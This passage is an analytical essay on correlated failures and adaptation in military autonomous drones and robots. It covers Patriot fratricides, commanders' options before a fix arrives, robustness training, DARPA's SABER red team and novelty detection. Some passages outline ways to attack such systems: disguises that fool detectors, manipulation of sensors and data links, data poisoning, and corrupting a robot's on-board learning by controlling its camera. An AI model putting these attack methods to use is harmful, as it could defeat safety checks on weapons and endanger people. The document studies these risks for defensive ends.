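Other Patriots had the same clock error, but they didn't all fail at once, because the error only became dangerous after a system had been running for a long time. Robots that share a flaw are more likely to fail together when they all face the same conditions, such as when the enemy uses a new paint pattern along the whole front.

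Suppose 100 robots each have a 10% chance of failing on a given day. On average 10 fail, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

If all 100 robots share one flaw that appears on 10% of days, either all of them fail on a given day or none do, and the standard deviation of the number of failures is 30. A commander who needs at least 71 working robots will then fall short on one day in ten. If each robot instead failed independently on 10% of days, the chance of falling short on a given day would be below one in ten million.

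Partial sharing also matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two robots' failures, the standard deviation for n robots with failure probability p is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

With ρ = 0.1 it is already 9.9, more than three times the independent value.

In these formulas, the day of failure is random. But an enemy who discovers the flaw can choose when to exploit it, and can do so in every sector at once. An army could limit the damage by using several different models, though it would then have more to maintain.

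A shared flaw is also easier to repair. Developers can correct it once and send the same file to all 100 robots, whereas 100 robots with different faults might need 100 investigations. Crews can also pool their evidence about a shared flaw. In the simple model, identical software makes each day in the gap more damaging but may shorten the gap. Which effect matters more depends on whether the army can survive until the fix arrives. A long campaign against supply trucks can tolerate a few weeks of poor performance, but an air-defence network may not survive a single night of it.

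### Wrong attacks and the time to stop them

A drone that flies past a truck and one that hits an ambulance count equally as failures in the success rate, but the harm from the ambulance strike has little to do with how many drones the unit uses per hit.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) says the potential damage from a malfunction depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the system runs before a person can correct it. A toaster that malfunctions for an hour does less damage than a car that does the same. For a weapon, the damage also depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Since identical systems are likely to share a flaw, Scharre adds up the potential damage from all those in use.

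A rough formula for the number of wrong attacks is

N × min(v × t, M)

where N is the number of faulty robots, v the number of wrong attacks each makes per hour, t the hours until someone stops them, and M the number of weapons each carries. Fifty robots with four weapons each, making one wrong attack an hour, will make 50 if someone stops them after an hour and 200 if nobody can. Here t may be minutes, while the repair time R is days or weeks. Switching the robots off ends the harm without restoring any of their effectiveness.

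Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons that could in principle use the same sensor and software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or suspected radar. The Harpy, a drone that dives onto radars it finds, can search for more than two and a half hours. If a fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. But each weapon carries only one warhead, so operators can limit the damage by stopping launches. A hypothetical reusable drone with several missiles and no human control could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Most attack drones in Ukraine are single-use, like the Harpy, which limits the damage each can do.

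Scharre's main military example is the Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a battery misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The equipment that should have recognised the aircraft as friendly also failed. The operator accepted the Patriot's identification and approved the attack, which killed the crew. Commanders then kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing.

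On 2 April a Patriot battery showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, apparently without realising or remembering that this would make it fire in automatic mode. The missile it launched hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never fully explained why the missile hit that aircraft.

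These two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there was about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. The rate per engagement indicates how far to trust the system once it fires, and the rate per sortie indicates the danger to a pilot.

Scharre argues that human control limited the damage because operators could halt the Patriot after each mistake. He thinks a fully autonomous version might have shot down many more aircraft. That is plausible for the Tornado misidentification, which could have happened again, but it is hypothetical.

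Scharre also argues that people provide protection because thousands of them are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The Tornado case weakens this argument. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", and operators who have all learned to trust the same system may well make the same mistake. The protection depends on operators checking the target independently.

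### CNA's case that procedures limit the risk

*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), written at the research organisation CNA, is more reassuring. Lewis reviewed common worries about military AI, including poor discrimination between soldiers and civilians, and judged the real risk from them to be low. Lewis argues that a weapon does not decide alone to use force, because planning, orders, rules of engagement, training and testing all restrict when and where people use it. If a robot has a known weakness, commanders can change those procedures to compensate.

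Lewis's best evidence comes from Afghanistan. After studies of several hundred incidents, the international force changed its tactics to reduce civilian casualties. For example, planners placed snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery and fewer air strikes. This left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure, and the force went on to cause fewer civilian casualties.

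The example shows that procedures can reduce harm without a change to the weapon, but that they also take time to correct. One shortcoming remained in the force's guidance through four versions before the studies led to a correction, and analysts had to repeat their work as enemy tactics changed. A robot that meets a new tactic may therefore be operating under rules that officers wrote for the previous one.

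Lewis answers such worries in general but does not directly address Scharre's argument about shared flaws. The two also describe the F/A-18 shootdown differently. According to Lewis, the Patriot misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and an overconfident operator approved the attack despite contrary information. In Scharre's account, the missile track was false and the operator may not have known that the battery would fire. Training against overconfidence would help in Lewis's version, but in Scharre's the operator would also need a clearer control panel.

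Lewis and Scharre disagree less than it appears. Among the risks that remain, Lewis lists fewer opportunities to communicate with autonomous systems and the lack of an operator to override them. These same conditions make Scharre's correction time long.

Later evidence gives both Scharre and Lewis some support. Nobody could have called off the Molniyas without antennas at Zaporizhzhia, which is the kind of danger Scharre feared. But a person had chosen the petrol station, so better software would have removed only part of the danger, and procedures protect civilians only if the people who write them want to. In support of Lewis, Ukraine says that a person authorises its drone strikes, and DevDroid has left automatic firing switched off on its machine gun. There appears to be no well-documented case from the war of a whole fleet attacking the wrong targets at once. That is mildly reassuring,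 but most drones there still have a human operator and carry a single warhead, so the war has hardly tested the weapons that worried Scharre most.

### What a commander can do before the fix arrives

A commander who learns that a countermeasure works can withdraw the affected drones, restrict their use, give people more control over them, accept the losses, or load a fix before testers have finished checking it.

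Withdrawing drones until they are repaired makes sense when they are scarce, because a repaired drone is five times as likely to hit its target (0.75 against 0.15). A unit that launches 100 a day through a 20-day gap gets 300 hits from 2,000 drones. If it saved those drones until after the repair, it would get 1,500 hits, provided it had enough crews and targets, but the enemy's trucks would deliver their loads in the meantime.

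Commanders may give up on a weapon that still works fairly well. When Allied aircrews heard in late 1943 that the Germans had a receiver for 10-centimetre radar, several squadrons switched their radar off. The Navy's *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* estimates, based on earlier months, that crews flying at night over the Bay of Biscay from October 1943 to January 1944 could have expected 149 contacts. They sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 probable ones disappeared after the radar had found them. Even if the receiver caused the whole shortfall, it reduced sightings by only 69%. Since radar usually searched several times as much sea per hour as the human eye, the squadrons would have found more U-boats by leaving it on.

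Attacks can also be useful when they miss. McCue concludes that the flights over the bay were effective mainly because they kept U-boats submerged and made them lose time at sea. Drones that often miss may still force trucks to travel at night or take longer roads, and withdrawing the drones would let the enemy use the road freely again.

Under a restriction, the robots stay in use only where the countermeasure doesn't work, or they stop doing the one thing that has become dangerous. A restriction can take very little time or effort if somebody has diagnosed the fault precisely. At Dhahran, it would have been a 90-second restart. A restriction that relies on an operator to remember a mode is much less dependable. The Patriots were supposed to be on standby when the second shootdown began, but the operator had a plausible reason to take them off standby.

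Adding human control raises L. If skilled pilots steer by hand and hit 40% of their targets during the gap, average success with a 20-day repair rises from 0.55 to 0.63, the same gain as cutting the repair time to about 12 days. Human control can also prevent wrong attacks if the pilots really check each target. But skilled pilots are scarce, and they can't steer if jamming cuts the link.

Accepting the losses is reasonable when the drones are cheap and their mistakes harm nobody else. At a 15% success rate, a $5,000 drone costs about $33,000 per hit, compared with about $6,700 at 75%. If destroying a loaded truck is worth more than $33,000 to the commander and drones are plentiful, the attacks can continue. The calculation changes if the countermeasure makes drones hit civilian vehicles, because the mistakes then harm the people inside.

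Loading a less-tested fix saves time but leaves more uncertainty. At 50 test flights a day, stopping after 60 clean flights instead of 300 saves nearly five days. A unit that launches 100 drones a day would launch 480 in that time and get almost 300 extra hits if the fix works fully. But 60 clean flights support only a 5% upper limit on the rate of dangerous mistakes, which allows for up to 24 among those 480 drones. With 300 clean flights, the limit would be 1%, or about five drones.

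These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. The commander also has to compare the fix with how the old model performs against the new tactic, because the old model may now be making dangerous mistakes too. On a road that civilians also use, a sensible compromise would be to load the early fix only on drones whose pilots approve every attack, and ground the others until the tests are finished.

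## Coping with new tactics before an update arrives

Drones become less useful if a commander grounds them until a fix arrives or assigns a pilot to each one. Developers can reduce the need for these measures by building robots that cope better with unfamiliar situations. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulations and games, and very little from combat.

### Training on varied and difficult situations

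The most direct method is to train the system on a wider range of situations, so that fewer enemy actions are unfamiliar to it. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, October 2026) tested this on simulated wildfires. Every ten minutes, a trained program gives each of ten firefighting aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting towns first. The program's score starts at 1 and falls with the burnt area, cost, emissions and deaths. It loses another point if the fire spreads beyond the map, which covers 10 by 10 kilometres. The study shows how this training copes with unfamiliar conditions, but it provides little evidence about enemies, because a fire doesn't choose its actions to defeat the aircraft.

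One coordinator trained on 150,000 fires around Palisades in California, where even random tactics contained 88% of fires. Another trained on the same number in the Pyrenees, a much harder landscape. The Palisades coordinator contained 98% of fires in Palisades but only 6% in the Pyrenees, about as many as random tactics did there. The Pyrenees coordinator contained 15.5% of fires in the Pyrenees and 95.5% in Palisades.

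A third coordinator trained on both places at once, with the same total number of fires, and did as well in each as the coordinator trained only there. Çetinkaya and colleagues then tested all three on Salamis, a Greek island where none of them had trained.

| Method of choosing tactics | Average score on Salamis |
|---|---|
| Coordinator trained on both places | 0.82 |
| Coordinator trained on the Pyrenees | 0.79 |
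| Fixed rule | 0.59 |
| Random tactics | 0.42 |
| Coordinator trained on Palisades | 0.38 |

Difficulty seems to have mattered more than variety. Training in the hard place instead of the easy one raised the score by 0.40, and adding the easy place raised it by only another 0.04. Three places are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that drone developers should collect pictures of half-hidden trucks before they collect more of trucks in plain view.

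Even within one place, a coordinator trained only on fires that started at one point scored 0.93 on a fire starting there, but −0.07 when fires could start anywhere in an area of four square kilometres. Hotter, drier and windier weather than any in training cut the best coordinator's score in Palisades from 0.97 to 0.38, still well above the fixed rule's 0.15. All the coordinators also had perfect information about the fire, which no commander has about an enemy.

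Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found a similar benefit for language-model agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. They took tasks that a model had already solved and identified a condition each solution relied on, such as permission to write to a folder. They then changed that condition without telling the agent, and kept only the tasks that could still be solved. A small model trained on 8,000 ordinary tasks solved 57% of ordinary test tasks but only 11% of changed ones. When changed versions replaced half of the training tasks, the model solved 60% of the ordinary test tasks and 29% of the changed ones.

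The training did not reduce success on ordinary tasks and more than doubled it on changed ones. But the same software generated the changes for training and testing, so they probably resembled each other more than an enemy's next tactic would resemble the previous one.

Developers can also add a hostile program to the training, as the Go researchers did, but constant attacks can make a robot so cautious that it performs badly in ordinary conditions. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid this with simulated teams. The hostile program chose which team member would malfunction and when, but was penalized each time. It therefore attacked when a malfunction would do the most harm, such as when simulated cars met at a junction. Teams trained this way performed up to 117% better in StarCraft,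 and up to 21% and 45% better in two simpler games. These best-case results concern malfunctioning teammates, but they are still relevant to drones because jamming can remove some members of a group during a mission.

### SABER's hostile testers

DARPA's SABER programme is assembling a red team, a group of specialists who play the enemy, to attack ground robots and drones that could enter service within one to three years. The team will look for weaknesses that developers have overlooked. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers usually test attacks on AI in much cleaner conditions than those on a battlefield. Nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risk to fielded systems remains largely unknown.

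Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. DARPA also quotes him as saying that an enemy might combine several such weaknesses, which tests of one weakness at a time would miss. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the robots in different tests. The results may therefore show how much a captured computer helps an enemy.

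The plan SIGNAL Media describes begins with four months of preparation and nine months of work on ground vehicles. The team then repeats the exercises with drones and writes up the lessons. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to a February article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the original timetable still holds, the red team is now working on ground vehicles and will reach drones in 2027. No results appear to be public yet.

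### More sensors and more models

A second sensor helps when one disguise can't fool both. Suppose a colour camera misses 60% of striped trucks and a thermal camera misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both cameras miss 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% of the trucks. But if the Russians also cover the engines, and the thermal camera then misses 70% of the trucks that the colour camera misses, both cameras miss 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of the trucks.

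The gain also depends on how the software combines the cameras' detections. If it reports anything that either camera detects, the robot gets the full benefit but also the false alarms of both. Two cameras that each raise a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes will together raise one in almost 10%. If the software reports only what both cameras detect, false alarms fall to 0.25%. But if the cameras' misses are independent, the robot then misses 68% of the striped trucks, more than it would with the colour camera alone.

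SABER should provide some evidence on this. Its drone has colour and thermal cameras. Its ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. When asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider effects on several. Some disguises, such as the Houthi forces' converted fishing boats, will get past any combination of sensors.

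A mixed fleet, in which different robots run different models, reduces the risk that all the robots fail at once. In the earlier example, one flaw disables all 100 robots on 10% of days. If four groups of 25 run different models, each with an independent flaw that disables the group on 10% of days, the average number of failures is still 10 a day, but the standard deviation falls from 30 to 15. A commander who needs at least 71 working robots then falls short only when two or more groups fail on the same day, which happens on about 5% of days, compared with 10% for the single-model fleet.

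Making the models' flaws independent is hard. Reifschneider's computed patterns hid boats much less often from a type of detector they weren't computed against, which supports mixing models. But ring attacks beat several Go programs, and switching KataGo to a different type of network didn't remove the weakness.

Singh and colleagues found even more overlap. They based their changes to the tasks on the assumptions of one model, GPT-5.5. When they also gave the changed tasks to models from several other companies, the agents ran into the changed component in 91–99% of attempts, and very few succeeded by a route that avoided it. Some of this overlap may come from the tasks, since the number of ways to save a file is limited. Still, models from different companies can make the same assumptions. Four drone models trained on the same pictures of plain green trucks might all miss a striped one.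 Giving each model different training pictures would probably do more to prevent this than changing the type of network.

### Detecting the unfamiliar and asking a person

If a robot could tell that something was unfamiliar, it could ask a person before acting. One common method measures how far a picture lies from the training pictures. Near the end of its calculation, a detector has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, z, that describe its features. Developers work out the average list, μ, for all training pictures with a given label, such as "truck", and a table, Σ, of how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The score for a new picture is then

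s = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The software scores a new object by its distance from the average truck in the training pictures, measured in units of the usual variation. If those trucks vary a lot in brightness, an unusually bright truck scores only slightly higher. The score rises much more if a feature that hardly ever varies changes by the same amount. When there are several labels, the software calculates a distance for each and keeps the smallest. It sends a request for help if that distance exceeds a threshold.

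Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose ordinary trucks score 10 on average and striped ones 14, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13.3 flags 64% of striped trucks and 5% of ordinary ones. Raising it to 14.65 cuts false alarms to 1% of ordinary trucks, but only 37% of striped trucks are then flagged.

False alarms matter more when the new tactic is rare. If a unit's drones film 1,000 trucks a day and 20 have stripes, the lower threshold produces about 13 correct alarms and 49 false ones. The higher threshold produces about 7 correct alarms and 10 false ones. When a tactic is new and a warning would be most valuable, most alarms are false at either threshold.

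The example also assumes that the detector has drawn a box round each truck. To catch trucks that it misses, the software would have to score every patch of ground. With 1,000 patches in a picture, even a 1% false-alarm rate means ten false alarms per picture. The method also works only if the disguise is unlike the detector's training pictures. A boat disguised as an ordinary fishing boat closely resembles the training pictures of fishing boats, so its score will be low.

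Detecting a new tactic is useful only if the robot has a sensible response. When jamming has cut its link, the robot can't ask an operator what to do, so it needs a safe default. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a military simulation that gives an agent 1 point for destroying the target without friendly casualties, half a point for detecting something new and aborting, and nothing for failing. Under these rules, an agent that detects something new should abort whenever its chance of success is below 50%. The scoring is crude because running out of time and getting friendly forces killed both score zero. A commander might require a much higher chance of success on a road that civilians use, and a lower one where the only risk is losing a drone.

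### What SAIL-ON measured

DARPA tested the detection of unfamiliar situations at length in its SAIL-ON programme. The programme aimed to develop AI that could act appropriately in such situations, which DARPA considered essential for military use. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reports that the programme defined novelty as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, including the other agents in it.

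*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes trials in which agents played Monopoly against three programmed opponents. Partway through a series of games, the evaluators changed the game, for instance by adding an action or altering how properties worked, and kept the change for the remaining games. Each agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, and the evaluators compared its share of wins before and after the change. They kept the changes secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

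*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that one team's agent detected between 32% and 90% of changes, depending on their type and difficulty. The agent won 76% of ordinary games but only 29% after one class of difficult changes, barely more than the 25% expected for each of four equally matched players.

The agent in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) did much better in another round. Independent evaluators tested it on more than 60 changes in at least 600 series of 100 games each. It detected the change in every series in eight of nine categories and in 80% of series in the ninth, with no false alarms. Its win rate fell by no more than about 7 percentage points in any category.

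The agent predicted the result of each move and compared it with what happened. For example, if a player with $500 pays a $50 fine to leave jail, the agent expects the player to have $450 left. If the player has $477 instead, the agent can work out that the fine is now $23, update that rule and plan its next moves accordingly. The changes it missed showed up only after certain moves, which it sometimes never made.

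Drones could use the same check when they can predict the right answer from physics. If the satellite signal puts a slow drone 500 metres from where it was a second ago, the signal is wrong. But no rule determines what the camera should see on a road, so the drone can't calculate that a truck is missing from the picture.

The trials were also easier than a war in two respects. First, the opponents used fixed strategies. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that their agent did not model its opponents' strategies or look for changes in them, and an enemy's new tactic is such a change. Second, many of the rule changes did little harm. In the team's tests, a version without the software for handling changes still won 68–76% of games, compared with 82–90% for the version with it.

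### Learning on board

A robot that changed its own model could in principle repair itself. Since nobody labels its pictures in flight, it would need another signal. One method makes the model more decisive. For each new picture, the robot calculates the entropy of its confidences,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

which is high when the model is unsure and zero when it is certain. The robot then shifts some of the model's numbers slightly to lower H. If the model is 60% confident in "truck" and 40% in "nothing", H is 0.67. At 95% and 5% it is 0.20, so the adjustment pushes the model towards whichever answer it already favours.

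Learning this way can help in fog, if the model's confidence drops but it still favours the right answer most of the time. It can backfire when the enemy has found a good disguise. The hypothetical detector that finds only 30% of repainted trucks favours the wrong answer for the other 70%, and learning from those answers would increase its confidence that they are not trucks.

A system can instead learn from results. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the video game Angry Birds, in which a player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. It applied eight kinds of change, such as stronger air turbulence, to each of five types of task. Learning agents practised on the ordinary tasks, then had 40 attempts at the changed ones. They had far more information than a drone would, because the researchers told them when the change began and they saw after each attempt whether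 they had passed.

Continued training alone helped little. For one kind of change, an agent with a frozen model passed 6% of tasks, and one that kept training passed 21%. With an added component designed to help it adapt to changes, the same agent passed 73%. But for two of the eight kinds of change, none of these agents passed more than about 1% of tasks, even with the component.

Combat provides poor feedback, especially for one-way drones, which don't return. A reconnaissance drone or ground robot may return many times, but there is rarely a record of what it missed. The best feedback probably comes from an operator who rejects a wrong detection box or draws a missing one, because each correction is a label from someone who has looked at the image.

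DARPA's lifelong learning programme, L2M, studied systems that learn one task after another. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) reports that the evaluators needed several measures to assess these systems. They did not try to pick a best system, because each environment called for a different learning strategy. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) defines two such measures for an agent that plays strategy games. One compares the agent's final reward on all its tasks with the rewards of specialists that each trained on a single task, so an agent that forgets old tasks scores badly. The other measures how fast and how well the agent learns compared with a single-task learner. Both measures need a reward for each task, which a drone seldom gets.

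An enemy can also corrupt what a robot learns. Suppose a robot keeps a running average of what normal ground looks like, and each new picture counts for 1% of it. After 100 pictures, or about three seconds of video, the old average makes up 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the new one. An enemy who controls what the camera sees for those few seconds could change most of what the robot treats as normal. Developers can slow the updates or reset the robot after each mission, but both measures also limit how much the robot can learn from a real change.

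The last problem is that a robot that keeps learning becomes different from the version that testers examined. Kapusta and colleagues call for continued monitoring and periodic retesting. If 100 robots each learn from their own missions, the army soon has 100 versions, and testers can learn little about any of them from 300 clean test flights of the original. West and colleagues had reason to consider learning during an engagement unrealistic for now. It is safer for robots to save unusual pictures in flight for developers to use afterwards, but the robots then have to wait for an update again.

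### Models that work from a description

A large vision-language model might avoid some of that wait. Developers train it on a huge number of pictures with captions. One part of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and another turns a phrase into a list of the same length, v. Training adjusts both so that

u·v / (|u| |v|)

is close to 1 when the phrase fits the picture and lower when it doesn't. An operator who has heard about the new paint could type "truck with black and white stripes", and the software would look for pictures that match. Nobody would have to retrain anything.

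This only works once somebody knows what to describe. The model was also trained on captioned pictures from the internet, which probably include many more plainly visible trucks seen from the roadside than half-hidden ones seen from the air. A proper test would compare the model with a small retrained detector on the same drone footage of disguised vehicles, and count false alarms as well as trucks found.

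The other difficulty is memory. A model with 2 billion parameters needs 200 times as much as a small detector with 10 million, which is probably too much for a cheap drone. The model would fit more easily on a server that analyses video from many drones, but the drones would then need a working link to the server.

Singh and colleagues' results suggest how much a description might help, although their agents typed commands and did not look at pictures. Seven large language models lost an average of 31 percentage points on one set of tasks when something had changed without warning. Telling them exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it, recovered 72% of the loss on average. If that carried over to robots, a one-line warning could provide much of the benefit of an update, and it could be sent over a weak radio link in seconds.

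The models often detected the change on their own but failed to adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each detected it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The weaker models more often repeated what had just failed. More time to reason helped two models considerably, while a third did worse at the highest reasoning setting than at the medium one.

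### How quickly people adapt

Handing the problem to a person assumes that people cope better. Scharre expressed a common view when he told the Association of the U.S. Army that people can "flexibly adapt on the fly to new circumstances" and AI systems can't. He said this around 2020, before today's large models, but his claim about people can still be tested.

Gamage and colleagues also gave their changed Angry Birds tasks to 47 volunteers, none of them experienced players. The volunteers noticed 90–100% of the changes, nearly always on the first task. The best of the programs that had to detect changes by themselves detected 27–65%, depending on the kind of change, and needed an average of 3 to 12 tasks to do so.

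People took longer to learn what to do. Each volunteer had four attempts at a changed task, and results for the first two can be calculated from the published averages for all four and for the last two. When the change was a visible new object, volunteers passed about 91% of the first two tasks and 95% of the last two. For one kind of change that they couldn't see before acting, they passed about 40% of the first two and 78% of the last two. People improved within four attempts, while the learning agents had 40. On one kind of change, the best agent ended up slightly ahead of the volunteers, with 75% against 69%.

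A pilot steering an attack drone may not get four attempts at the same target, but pilots, unlike the volunteers, can tell each other what worked.

Armed forces adapt much more slowly than individual people. The U-boat command was slow to respond to 10-centimetre radar, as Ukraine was to fibre-optic drones. In such cases, somebody has to persuade an organisation that its explanation is wrong, or build factories, and an individual's ability to spot a new tactic quickly doesn't help with either task.

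People also have limited time. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, and alarms arrive at random. If one arrives per minute on average, the operator is busy half the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 15 seconds. At 1.8 alarms per minute, the average wait rises to 135 seconds, in which a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers more than two kilometres. A successful new tactic can cause such a surge because many drones meet it at once. An army that relies on people as a fallback therefore needs spare operators, or drones that can circle while they wait.

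The operator also has to trust the machine to the right degree. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted theirs too much, but operators can trust a machine too little after seeing it fail. AUSA describes Army-led research in which a person worked through a training course with a small ground robot that made occasional errors. The person's confidence in the robot's reliability never fully recovered, even if it made no more mistakes. A crew that has watched its drones fly past striped trucks for three weeks may keep steering by hand after the repaired model arrives, unless somebody shows them that it works.
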